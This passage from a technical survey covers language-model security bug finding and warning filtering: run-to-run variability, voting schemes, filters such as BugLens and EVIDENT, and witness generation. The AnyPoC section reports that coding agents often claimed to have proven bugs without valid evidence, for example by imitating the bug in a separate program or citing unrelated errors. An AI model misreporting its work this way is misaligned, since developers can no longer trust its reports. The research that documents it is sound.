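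Even the real bugs reported vary from run to run. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* counted only security bugs that passed an independent review and a test with working attack code. It measured the Jaccard overlap between two runs A and B of each model configuration, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no bugs in common. Across the 24 configurations, the overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, with most values near 0.5. Two average Pillow scans have an overlap of about 0.6. GLM-5.3, which found the most bugs, reported 127 in one run and 115 in the other, but only 82 were in both. Gemma-4-31B had the highest overlap and one of the shortest lists, with 19 and 23 bugs.

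Factors other than chance also affect these overlaps. Each model reviewed its own findings before the independent check, so a bug could be missing from a run because the model overlooked it or because the model found it and then rejected it. The settings also changed between runs for some models. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, used a high reasoning setting in the first run and the default adaptive setting in the second, and its confirmed bugs rose from 35 to 64. Qwen 3.8 ran on a different provider's servers the second time.

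Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript projects. They work for Snyk, which sells a conventional analyser, Snyk Code, and they used Snyk Code's output as the reference, so it scores 100% by construction. Findings that matched the reference were usually repeated in every run, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five. Findings outside the reference were much less stable, since only 22 of 161 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in just one.

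Findings in the reference were more stable than findings outside it, but part of this difference may come from how the two groups were scored. A model got credit for a reference finding if it named the right type of vulnerability anywhere in the project. A finding outside the reference counted as the same only if its type, file and line all matched, so a slightly different line number made it count as a new finding. The findings outside the reference also included at least one likely real bug, so the difference doesn't show that real bugs are stable and false alarms are not.

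### Combining several runs

The three main ways to combine several reports on the same code are the *union*, which keeps everything that any run reported; the *intersection*, which keeps only what all runs reported; and the *majority vote*, which keeps what more than half of the runs reported.

The union of the bugs reported by several runs is sound if at least one run reports every real bug, and the intersection is complete if at least one run has no false alarms. A majority vote over three runs is sound if two of the runs are sound, and complete if two are complete. A run by a language model usually has neither property, so the choice of method depends on how often the model misses real bugs and how often it raises false alarms.

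Suppose a program has 100 real bugs and 200 harmless candidates. In any one run, the model reports each real bug with a probability of 70% and each harmless candidate with a probability of 10%. If all these outcomes are independent, three runs have the following average results:

| Method | Missed bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 30 | 20 |
| union of three | 100 × 0.3³ ≈ 3 | 200 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 54 |
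| majority of three | 22 | 6 |
| intersection of three | 100 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 66 | 200 × 0.1³ = 0.2 |

The union of the runs' reports nearly eliminates missed bugs but almost triples the number of false alarms. The intersection does the reverse. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but it improves recall only for bugs that a single run finds more than half the time, and it tends to discard the bugs that are hardest to find. For example, a bug that the model finds in 30% of runs has a 22% chance of being reported by a majority of three runs and a 66% chance of being in their union.

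Combining the results of repeated runs is most useful when something other than the model checks each result. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent write programs to trigger known bugs in the Linux kernel, and a crash counted as success. The agent succeeded in 56 of 100 cases in one run and in 64% after repeated runs. The repeated runs did not add doubtful reports, because a failed attempt produced no crash.

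### When runs fail on the same bugs

Repeated runs in the Linux experiment helped less than they would have if every run had an independent 56% chance of success on every case. Two runs would then have been enough to succeed at least once on 81% of cases. The gain was smaller because the cases differ in difficulty. An agent succeeds on some nearly every time and on others almost never, so repeated runs mostly succeed and fail on the same ones.

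The voting example changes sharply if bugs differ in this way. Suppose the model always finds 58 of the 100 real bugs, finds 24 of them half the time and never finds the other 18. It also always reports 8 of the 200 harmless candidates, reports 24 half the time and never reports the rest. A single run still finds 70 bugs and raises 20 false alarms on average, so nobody could tell the two situations apart from one run's averages. Combining three runs gives very different results:

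| Method | Missed bugs if independent | Missed bugs if difficulty varies | False alarms if independent | False alarms if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one run | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| union of three | 3 | 21 | 54 | 29 |
| majority of three | 22 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| intersection of three | 66 | 39 | 0.2 | 11 |

The majority vote now gives no improvement on average. The union still helps, but it can't include the 18 bugs that the model misses in every run. The intersection still contains the 8 harmless candidates that the model reports in every run.

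The Pillow scans fit this second pattern. If each of the 243 places had an independent 55.3% chance of appearing in a scan, three scans would have covered 91% of them and five would have covered 98%. The actual figures were 76% and 86%. Under the same assumption, about one place would have appeared in all ten scans and about one in only a single scan, but the actual counts were 56 and 55. Multiplying the miss rate of a single scan by itself therefore greatly overestimates how much repeated scans can find.

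### Stable answers that are wrong

Repeated runs can all agree and still be wrong if the model makes the same mistake every time, and pooling their results won't reveal a bug that they all missed. None of the 90 runs by Neef and colleagues found the vulnerability in the plugin Responsive Lightbox, although the published attack worked when the researchers tried it. The plugin first makes text safe to display and then rewrites it so that it becomes dangerous again. According to their reasoning logs, the models that examined this code treated the cleaning step as making an attack impossible. The attack also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to ignore the code.

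False alarms can also recur in every run. One of Snyk's test projects builds a database query from user input and passes it to a function called `dbQuery`. The function only prints the text and returns an empty list, but the code looks like a classic vulnerability, and the models reported it in all 25 runs. In another project, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk Code had missed, and this program did send the query to a database. Because both findings were equally repeatable, telling which one was real required checking the code behind the function call.

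## Why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming a bug

A single file name can prove that flow 5 on the photo site is a real bug. If a member uploads a picture called `cat.jpg;reboot` and the server restarts while making the thumbnail, the bug exists, even if the reasoning behind the attempt was weak. Dismissing the warning is harder because it means claiming that no file name, under any setting and after any earlier requests, can make the server run an attacker's command.

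Let E(P) be the set of all possible executions of a program P, and let e be the error that a warning describes. Then:

- the warning is a real bug if some execution in E(P) reaches e;
- the warning is a false alarm if no execution in E(P) reaches e.

A model can confirm a bug with a witness that anyone can run, but it usually has only an argument for dismissing a warning. As with testing, failing to find a witness doesn't prove that argument right. A wrong dismissal is also less likely to be caught, because the warning disappears from the report and nobody looks at it again. A wrongly kept warning wastes some of a developer's time, but the developer will probably notice the mistake.

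### LLift and BugLens

Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection*, built LLift for one type of bug in the Linux kernel, using a variable before the program has given it a value. They started from the analyser UBITect, whose fast first stage produced about 140,000 warnings. Its slower second stage, which follows individual paths through the code, ran out of time or memory on about 53,000 of them.

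LLift uses GPT-4 to judge these undecided warnings. It dismisses a warning only if GPT-4 classifies an earlier function call as one that *must* set the variable, rather than one that *may* set it. In one false alarm, the code calls `sscanf` to read four numbers from a string and uses them only if `sscanf` returns a count of at least four values read. The call can leave some of the variables unset, but the code never uses them in that case.

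In a random sample of 300 undecided warnings, LLift kept ten, of which five were real bugs. The researchers found no real bugs among the warnings it dismissed. But a filter that dismissed 45% of real bugs would still keep all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). LLift also kept all 52 bugs that UBITect had found by itself, although these were easier because none involved a condition like the one on `sscanf`.

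When the researchers just asked GPT-4 to check the code for such bugs, it found 2 of the 13 real bugs in a set of 40 warnings. LLift found all 13, but the comparison is biased in its favor because it had already reported those bugs in a larger run.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes BugLens, which filters warnings about untrusted data. The analyser Suture produced 251 warnings about Android's kernel drivers, but only 24 were real bugs, a precision of 0.10. With OpenAI's model o3-mini, BugLens cut the false alarms from 227 to 9 and kept all 24 bugs, raising precision to 0.72.

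BugLens first has the model assume that an attacker fully controls the suspicious value and that none of the checks in the code work. If the value still couldn't cause harm, BugLens dismisses the warning. Otherwise the model collects the checks along the route and works out what each one does and under which conditions. This order counters the tendency the researchers observed in models to treat the presence of a check as proof of safety. Their example is a function that limits a number only if a configuration option is on. Without the instruction to ignore checks in the first step, o3-mini dismissed 5 of 22 real bugs. With the instruction, o3-mini dismissed none but passed 38 false alarms to the next step instead of 13.

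The zero losses did not carry over to most other models. These are the results for 120 warnings, 22 of them real bugs:

| Model | Real bugs dismissed, simple question | False alarms kept, simple question | Real bugs dismissed, BugLens | False alarms kept, BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
| o1 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7 |
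| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

All these models are now old. With Gemini and Claude, the detailed procedure removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also dismissed more than half of the real bugs. Li, Pei and colleagues chose o3-mini as their main model because it did best on this task, so its perfect score is partly a result of that choice. In individual runs, o3-mini also dismissed some real bugs, but a majority vote corrected these errors.

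People also dismiss real bugs. Suture's developers had wrongly rejected four of the 24 in their own review, and BugLens kept all four. One of these bugs involved a check that looked effective but could be bypassed. Such errors make any count of lost bugs less certain, because researchers usually rely on human labels to decide which dismissed warnings were real.

### Path conditions and an industrial trial

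A dismissal is more convincing if a program has checked the argument for it. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4PFA. In this system, a model collects the conditions that must hold for execution to get from source to sink and translates them into formulas. The solver Z3 then determines whether the conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, no execution can take the path, and LLM4PFA dismisses the warning.

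One false alarm from the Linux kernel was a warning that the code could use a pointer, `tun_info`, when it was null (pointing to nothing). The code uses the pointer only when two variables, `connected` and `md`, are both true, and they can both be true only if `tun_info` is not null. The path in the warning therefore requires the pointer to be both null and not null.

LLM4PFA removed 72% of the false alarms for null-pointer bugs, 86% for buffer overflows and 96% for use-after-free. Only the null-pointer warnings included real bugs, and it dismissed 3 of the 45 real bugs (7%). The results for the other two types therefore don't show how many real bugs such an aggressive filter would dismiss. With three other models, LLM4PFA dismissed between 10% and 17% of the real null-pointer bugs.

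Z3 is exact about the formulas it receives, but the language model writes those formulas and can get them wrong. LLM4PFA missed three bugs, and it dismissed one of them because it had extracted a path condition incorrectly. A simpler version of the system kept this bug only because its solver failed and it treated the warning as unresolved.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested such filters on 433 warnings about advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of these warnings, 328 were false alarms and 105 were real bugs. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, so reviewing the false alarms alone would take 55 to 110 hours. A filter that combined a model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. Across all the techniques, judging a warning cost at most 12 cents.

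The paper's summary describes the filter's recall only as "high". Even 95% recall would mean wrongly dismissing about five of the 105 real bugs. The researchers also left out warnings whose surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable, and these may be the ones a model is most likely to misjudge.

Wagner, Mueller and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep every real weakness while filtering warnings from the OWASP Benchmark, a test suite for web security tools, and from a real project. Some models identified about 62.5% of the false alarms. This result can't be compared directly with the Tencent result because the warnings were different, but a filter that must not lose any bugs generally has to keep more false alarms.

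### The audio driver

A convincing dismissal can be wrong. For example, both a model-based filter and human reviewers overlooked a bug in an Android audio driver. Li and colleagues use this bug to motivate their system EVIDENT.

The driver receives a number from a user's program and copies that many values, minus one, into a list called `items`. The list has 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. The code works as follows:

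1. It rejects the number if it is greater than 16.
2. It stores the number in a variable `n`.
3. It writes to `items[1]`, `items[2]` and so on, up to `items[n − 1]`.

If `n` is at most 16, the last write goes to `items[15]` and everything is safe. The check seems to guarantee this, and it stands right before the loop. But the number arrives as a 64-bit integer and `n` holds only 32 bits. The conversion keeps the lowest 32 bits, which amounts to adding or subtracting multiples of 2³² until the result fits. An attacker can send

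−(2³² − 17) = −4,294,967,279

This number is negative, so it is not greater than 16 and passes the check. The conversion then adds 2³²:

−(2³² − 17) + 2³² = 17

So `n` is 17, and the loop writes to `items[16]`, just past the end of the list.

| Number sent | Passes the check? | Value of `n` | Last write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 10 | `items[9]`, safe |
| 17 | no | none | none |
| −1 | yes | −1 | none |
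| −(2³² − 17) | yes | 17 | `items[16]`, outside the list |

About half of all negative 64-bit integers turn into a 32-bit number above 16. But a reviewer thinking about sensible inputs, such as counts between 0 and 16, wouldn't consider these, and the few lines around the check don't show that the input has 64 bits.

### How EVIDENT checks a dismissal

Frama-C's Eva plug-in, the sound analyser that met NIST's criteria, is precise enough to find this bug because it can follow the whole range of possible numbers through the check and the conversion. But running an analysis that precise on an entire kernel is impractical, and analysing the function alone leaves out the objects and settings it depends on.

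EVIDENT has a model write an analysis harness that supplies this context. The process has five steps:

1. A conventional analyser reports a warning, together with the route of the data and the chain of function calls that leads to the sink.
2. The model looks up definitions in the kernel's source and writes a short C program. This harness creates the objects that the driver expects and calls one of the functions in the chain.
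3. Every relevant numeric input gets the full range of its type. The model chooses where an input goes, but the type in the kernel's code determines which values it can take.
4. EVIDENT checks the harness against the reported route. If a check fails, the model gets a chance to repair the harness.
5. Eva analyses the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness has passed every check and Eva proves that the reported error cannot occur in it. It keeps all other warnings, including those it could not resolve.

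Without step 3, the model could build its mistake into the harness. For the audio driver, it might limit the number to between 0 and 16, the range normal programs use. Eva would then correctly prove that the harness is safe, even though the driver is not.

Eva's proof about a harness H says something about the original program P only if

e can occur in P ⇒ e can occur in H

A harness that allows too much, for example because it skips a check made by an earlier function, can preserve a false alarm but cannot hide a bug. The danger is a harness that allows too little. The checks in step 4 look for three such mistakes, each of which occurred in practice:

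| Check | Mistake it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| input range | the harness narrows an input before calling the driver | it stopped early if an index was too large |
| sink reachability | the analysis ends before the reported operation | an object with the wrong layout caused an invalid memory access |
| path reachability | execution bypasses part of the reported route | a missing function pointer sent it down a fallback path |

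### What each filter discarded

Li and colleagues used their 200 warnings about Android drivers to compare EVIDENT with filters that let a model decide. They took the majority result of three runs. For BugLens, they turned off the step that assesses harm, because the test counted any reachable error as a bug.

| Model | Filter | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
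| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 (64%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 (79%) | 14 (35%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 (78%) | 18 (45%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missed bugs | 123 (77%) | 11 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 (61%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 (79%) | 14 (35%) |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 (59%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 (83%) | 17 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 (49%) | 0 |
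| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 (18%) | 4 (10%) |

Codex dismissed 18 real bugs even though it could search the whole kernel source. Adding an instruction about the danger of missing bugs reduced this to 11 and barely changed the number of false alarms it removed, so the instruction was worth including but far from enough.

The model-based filters look better when judged only by accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. With GPT-5.5, BugLens reached 76.5% and EVIDENT 71%. But dismissing all 200 warnings would have scored 80%, higher than any filter in the table, while losing every real bug. BugLens removed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT, which would save a reviewer four to eight hours at Tencent's 10 to 20 minutes per warning, but it also dismissed 14 more real bugs.

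With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 98 of the 200 warnings for people to review. Each warning cost about 50 cents and took about ten minutes, mostly for Eva's analysis. Of the 58 false alarms that remained, 22 involved safety checks that were in the harness but that Eva was too imprecise to use. In another 21, simplified stand-ins for kernel functions left out limits that the real functions impose.

Li and colleagues also changed parts of the design to see which ones protected the real bugs:

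| Input values | Harness checks | Final decision | False alarms removed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen by the model | no | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| full range | no | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| full range | yes | GPT-5.5, after seeing Eva's result | 98 | 4 |
| full range | yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

The full input ranges made the largest difference. Eight of the nine losses in the first row happened because the model had restricted a value too tightly. Giving the final decision back to the model made the results worse, even though it had Eva's analysis. It then dismissed four bugs, and in three of them it reasoned incorrectly about C's integers, which also make the audio driver hard.

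With GPT-5.5, the harness checks kept only one real bug from being dismissed. They mattered more for the three weaker models, which together failed to produce a valid harness in six cases involving real bugs. EVIDENT kept those six warnings because it never dismisses a warning it cannot resolve.

### What zero losses in 40 leaves open

Li and colleagues state that their checks do not prove that every bug in the original program also occurs in the harness. The checks examine each number separately, so they can miss a harness that rules out some combinations of numbers. They also let the model decide how objects connect. If a bug occurs only when two pointers refer to the same object, a harness that creates two separate objects would remove the bug, even if every number had its full range and Eva could reach every reported point. Some analysers avoid this gap by using a model only where a wrong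 answer cannot affect soundness.

The test results cannot rule out such losses either. If EVIDENT dismissed each real bug independently with probability p, it would keep all 40 with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. That probability is 5% when p is about 7%, so the result is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 7% at the 95% confidence level. With a loss rate of 2%, a test like this would show no losses about 45% of the time.

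Even that calculation assumes that the 40 bugs are typical of those EVIDENT will handle in use. But 39 of them came from one analyser, Suture, and from two parts of the kernel, the code for sound and for I2C, a type of hardware connection. Running four models on the same 40 bugs adds some evidence, but much less than 160 different bugs would. The researchers had also developed the checks using harnesses for the same 200 warnings they later used in the evaluation. Those harnesses did come from a different model, and the checks stayed fixed during the evaluation.

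The results are still strong evidence that EVIDENT loses fewer bugs than the filters that let a model decide. If EVIDENT had the 27.5% loss rate of the most careful GPT-5.5 filter, its chance of keeping all 40 bugs would be about one in 400,000.

### Repeated verdicts on test suites

Model-based filters have done much better on standard test programs than on the Android warnings. *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on three collections of C programs. Juliet contains small programs with planted flaws, FormAI contains programs written by language models, and SV-COMP comes from a competition for verification tools.

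The researchers ran each model several times and checked whether the verdicts agreed. For FormAI, they also had the model read the reasoning from each run and then choose a verdict. With these measures, o4-mini and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, kept at least 98% of real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of false alarms in every collection.

Juliet is weak evidence because models have probably seen it in training. Even after the researchers removed identifying details from its programs, o4-mini could often identify the test case. The researchers therefore base their general conclusions mainly on FormAI. They labelled its warnings themselves and never published the labels.

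A loss of at most 2% is far below the 28% to 45% for GPT-5.5, a newer model, on the Android warnings. Much of the difference probably comes from the programs. In a small program, the model can see every check and type that affects the result. In the kernel, the deciding fact may be in another file, as with the type of the number in the audio driver.

Klieber and colleagues also had the model write programs to trigger the reported flaws. A separate validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence of a real bug. They had no equivalent evidence for dismissing a warning. The best support was that the model had given the same verdict in several runs.

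### Why models question alarms more than assurances

A model can dismiss a real bug because it misreads the code or because it draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Trusting the Tool* first looked for misreadings. It had a DeepSeek model work out step by step what short Python programs would print, then extracted 1,257 factual claims from the model's reasoning. The 337 claims about program structure could be checked against each program's control and data flow, and all were correct. The few errors concerned values in a particular run, such as the length of a text or the number of times a loop repeats.

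This suggests that misreading the code's structure is not the main problem in short programs, but the result may not extend to kernel code. Python's integers have no fixed size, so the mistake in the audio driver could not have occurred in this test.

The main experiments tested how models use information from an analyser. The researchers took pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, one vulnerable and one repaired, and added notes about the code, some of them deliberately false. A false assurance stated that the check missing from a vulnerable function was present, and a false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked a check. They compared each with true notes about the same operations.

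False assurances significantly lowered the rate at which five of the 11 model configurations detected real bugs, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes improved it. One DeepSeek model detected 64% of vulnerable functions under false assurances, down from 75%, and correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions under false alarms, up from 67%.

The model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. This may be because an alarm about a missing check gives the model something to look for, and finding the check settles the question, while an assurance that the check exists gives it a reason to stop looking.

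Refuting an assurance is also harder because it means noticing that something is absent. When the researchers asked the same model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so most of the difference came from the model not checking. But some functions had several false claims. The model refuted all of them in 48 of 57 repaired functions with false alarms, and in 36 of the 57 matching vulnerable functions with false assurances.

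Extra instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose this wording. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. In a small preliminary test, turning the analyser's notes into a checklist made the results worse. The model judged both functions correctly in 5 or 6 of 30 pairs, down from 10 without any notes, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list.

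A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call judged the function after seeing which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing it under true notes. A Qwen model's detection rate rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points under true notes, but both changes could be chance.

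## When a reported bug is true if the model saw only part of the program

Running a witness on the real program tests the reported bug against all of the program's code. A language model that reports a bug has usually read much less, perhaps one function or the few files that an agent chose to open, so whether its report is true can depend on code it never saw.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, illustrate this with a short C function that receives a record `s` and takes three steps:

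1. It points `p` at the numbers in the record's field `a`.
2. It calls `memset` to overwrite the whole record with zeros.
3. It returns `p[0]`, the first of those numbers.

Whether the function always returns zero depends on the definition of the record, which is in another part of the program, so reading the function more carefully cannot settle it. If `a` is an inline array, the numbers are inside the record, so `memset` sets them to zero and the function always returns zero. If `a` is a pointer, the record contains only the address of numbers stored elsewhere. `memset` erases that address, but `p` already has a copy of it and the numbers don't change, so the function returns the first number.

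### Completions and completion models

Liu and colleagues call the visible code a *fragment*, f. A *completion* C ⊇ f is the unchanged fragment plus additional code, such as the missing types and functions. A *completion model* M(f) is the set of completions that someone is willing to consider. One model might include everything that compiles. A stricter one might include only completions in which the missing functions keep their contracts, behaving as their documentation or names suggest.

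A claim Q about the fragment can then have two meanings:

- existential, written M(f) ⊨∃ Q: at least one completion in M(f) makes Q true;
- universal, written M(f) ⊨∀ Q: every completion in M(f) makes Q true.

A completion counts only if Q applies to it, so completions that don't compile don't count for a claim about a running program. "This function has a bug" is normally an existential claim, while "this function is safe" and the dismissal of a warning are universal claims. In the `memset` example, if M(f) includes the pointer version, the existential claim "the function can return something other than zero" is true and the universal claim "it always returns zero" is false.

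Admitting more completions makes existential claims easier to satisfy and universal claims harder. The real program P is just one completion, and if M(f) includes it, then

M(f) ⊨∀ Q ⇒ P ⊨ Q ⇒ M(f) ⊨∃ Q

where P ⊨ Q means that Q is true of P. Neither arrow works in reverse. A bug report can therefore be correct about M(f) and still be a false alarm about P. If M(f) leaves out P, even a correct proof of safety for all of M(f) can miss a bug in P. The reviewers who overlooked the bug in the Android audio driver made a similar mistake, because they considered only sensible inputs.

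Liu and colleagues conclude that a claim about a fragment is correct only relative to a completion model. This fits library functions well, since many of their callers don't exist yet. But when a bug report is about a finished program, the maintainers can look up the missing code, so there is usually a definite answer to whether the report is true.

### The strcpy report

On 28 December 2023, the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, received a report of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a memory area. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw signs that a language model had written the reporter's replies, and Liu and colleagues classify the report as AI-generated.

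The function creates 16 random bytes and passes them to `Curl_base64_encode`, which returns them as text along with the text's length. If the length is 40 or more, the function stops with an error. Otherwise it uses `strcpy` to copy the text into a 40-byte buffer. `strcpy` doesn't receive the buffer's size and copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. The copy's safety therefore depends on the check before it and on the encoder, whose code is elsewhere.

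Suppose the encoder meets two contracts: the text ends with a zero byte, and the reported length is correct. Then the text is shorter than 40 characters whenever execution reaches `strcpy`, so it fits in the buffer. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so 16 bytes become 24 characters, or 25 bytes including the zero byte. The real encoder meets both contracts, so the report is false.

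Liu and colleagues also wrote a completion that makes the report true. Their replacement encoder returns 40 characters with no end marker but gives the length as 20. This code compiles and passes the check, and `strcpy` then writes past the end of the buffer. GPT-5 rejected the completion as inconsistent with how such an encoder normally behaves, and found no reasonable encoder that would cause the overflow.

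Assuming that every function follows the usual conventions would also be a mistake, because C's own `strncpy` can produce text without an end marker. A completion model strict enough to rule this out may miss a real bug, while one that is too permissive leads to false alarms.

Stenberg recounts in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the project closed the report that afternoon, after three readings of the code and repeated questions to the reporter. False reports like this take up maintainers' time, although Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that AI tools have also found flaws in curl that other tools missed.

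Curl has since banned `strcpy` from its source code. *no strcpy either* (2025) explains that a size check and the copy it protects can become separated over decades of edits. The replacement function takes the buffer's size and the text's length, and checks them immediately before copying. A reader can now see the check and the copy together, but the caller still has to supply the correct sizes.

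### Building the missing code

Liu and colleagues' tool WitGen tests a bug report by having a model write the missing code. Coding agents such as Codex can use it as follows:

1. The model receives the fragment and the claimed bug, and writes the smallest completion that would explain the claim.
2. WitGen compiles the completion and runs it with an input that the model supplies.
3. A separate check decides whether the bug occurred. For memory errors, this can be AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses while a program runs.
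4. If the attempt fails, the model revises the completion or writes another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

A successful result consists of a completion and an execution that shows the bug. The compiler and the separate check can confirm that the program runs and that the error occurs, but only the model judges whether the added code is reasonable.

The evaluation used GPT-5.4 in Codex, with at most three attempts per report. It covered 50 published vulnerabilities, 12 false reports that curl's developers had rejected, and 30 claims, half of them true, about short programs from coding contests. For the vulnerabilities and the curl reports, the model saw only the relevant function and a short description of the alleged bug.

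WitGen produced witnesses for 43 of the 50 vulnerabilities and all 15 true claims about contest programs. It also produced witnesses for 11 of the 27 false reports by relying on unrealistic assumptions. The researchers repeated the test on the false reports with two other sets of instructions:

| False reports | Witnesses if any compiling completion is allowed | Witnesses with default instructions | Witnesses after adding context |
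|---|---|---|---|
| curl, 12 reports | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| contest programs, 15 claims | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The `strcpy` report got a witness only when any completion that compiled was allowed. The zeros in the last column show that missing context explains the remaining witnesses, but they don't predict how WitGen would do on new reports, because the researchers added the context by hand to match answers they already had. They gave no such results for real bugs, so it is unclear whether the extra context would also have removed witnesses for real bugs.

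With the default instructions, a witness is weaker evidence of a real bug than the 43 successes make it seem. WitGen found witnesses for 89% of the real bugs and 41% of the false reports. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, 10 of them real. At those rates, about 9 real bugs and 37 false reports would get a witness, so about one witness in five would be for a real bug.

Three of the false curl reports show what a fragment can leave out:

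- **The caller's duties.** A small function writes one character into a buffer without checking for space. WitGen's witness called it twice with a one-byte buffer. In curl, the caller has to make sure there is room first.
- **How the program runs.** Another report described a memory error that needs two threads, or parallel lines of execution, to change the same list of cookies at once. Curl's developers replied that this code never runs that way.
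- **The platform.** A third report required the current time to exceed the largest 64-bit signed integer. The C standard doesn't fix the size of the type that stores the time, so a completion can define a 65-bit version, but curl's developers rejected the report as impossible in practice.

An agent that opens more files can find some of these facts, but it still has to stop somewhere and make assumptions about the rest. CREED, the system that lists developers' beliefs, therefore states the conditions under which each suspected flaw would be real. For example, it can report that a pointer causes an error if the caller hasn't checked it, so the reader knows what to look up. The reader still has a lot to check. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* reports an average of 7.9 findings for each known vulnerability that CREED explained.

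### When the test program causes the crash

The same problem affects fuzzing, a way of testing software with huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. A library can't run by itself, so a fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the library's functions. The harness is a kind of completion, and it can cause a genuine crash by using the library incorrectly.

*FuzzAgent* (2026) shows how common this is. Three earlier tools that use language models to write harnesses attributed 844 distinct crashes to library bugs, but manual review confirmed only 10. FuzzAgent, which examines crashes more closely, attributed 128 crashes to library bugs, and 102 were real. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), another system produced 15 real crashes and 43 false ones. In many of the false ones, the harness called an internal function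 before putting the library into the required state.

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a harness to be free of bugs itself, follow the library's rules for calling its functions, respect the boundary between public and internal functions, and test code that matters for security. A harness respects that boundary only if any crash it causes can be reproduced at the same place by a harness that uses only public functions and follows the library's rules. This rules out crashes that occur only when a harness bypasses the library's own checks. No algorithm can decide in every case whether this condition holds, so their system tests a simpler one, whether public functions can reach the code at all.

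The system's checks kept 58 crashes caused by harness mistakes out of its bug reports. Of the 42 reports it submitted, developers confirmed or fixed 29, rejected 2 and had not given a final answer on 11. The rejection rate of 4.8% could therefore still rise.

### Testing the real program

Running the real program through its normal inputs avoids inventing the missing code. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, had agents try this on suspected bugs in large systems such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and found that ordinary coding agents often claimed success without valid evidence. Some agents wrote a separate program that imitated the suspected bug and never ran the real code. Others called internal functions directly, used an unrealistic set-up, or presented an unrelated error as proof.

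AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. The first checks the facts in the bug report, and the second writes a test and runs it. A third agent, which can't see the second one's reasoning, decides what sign the bug should produce. It then runs the test again in a fresh environment and looks for that sign.

Zhao and colleagues tested AnyPoC on 192 reports. Half came from their own bug finder, and the false reports in that half were ones that AnyPoC had already rejected, which favours it. The fairer test is therefore the other half, which came from other people:

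| Agent | False reports rejected, of 48 | Real bugs with a valid witness, of 48 | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 3 | 17 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with the same agent and model | 40 | 24 | $5.02 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 24 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with the same agent and model | 47 | 26 | $2.61 |

The costs are averages over all 192 reports, and newer models have replaced both of these models. AnyPoC was much better at rejecting false reports, but it still failed to produce a valid witness for about half of the real bugs.

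### What runtime evidence costs

Testing a finding by running code costs far more than having a model read the code. A gpt-5-mini scan with BugStone-E2E cost about two cents per candidate, while AnyPoC cost $2.61 to $5.02 per report. The two systems do different tasks, but the cost gap helps explain why runtime tests usually come last and cover only some of the findings.

For its runtime tests, BugStone-E2E first has an agent build the target program in an isolated environment. Another agent then tries to make one finding occur at a time, and BugStone-E2E resets the environment after each attempt so that the tests can't affect each other. Wu and colleagues grade the findings from their 14 projects by the strength of the evidence:

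| Evidence | Findings | Share of all findings |
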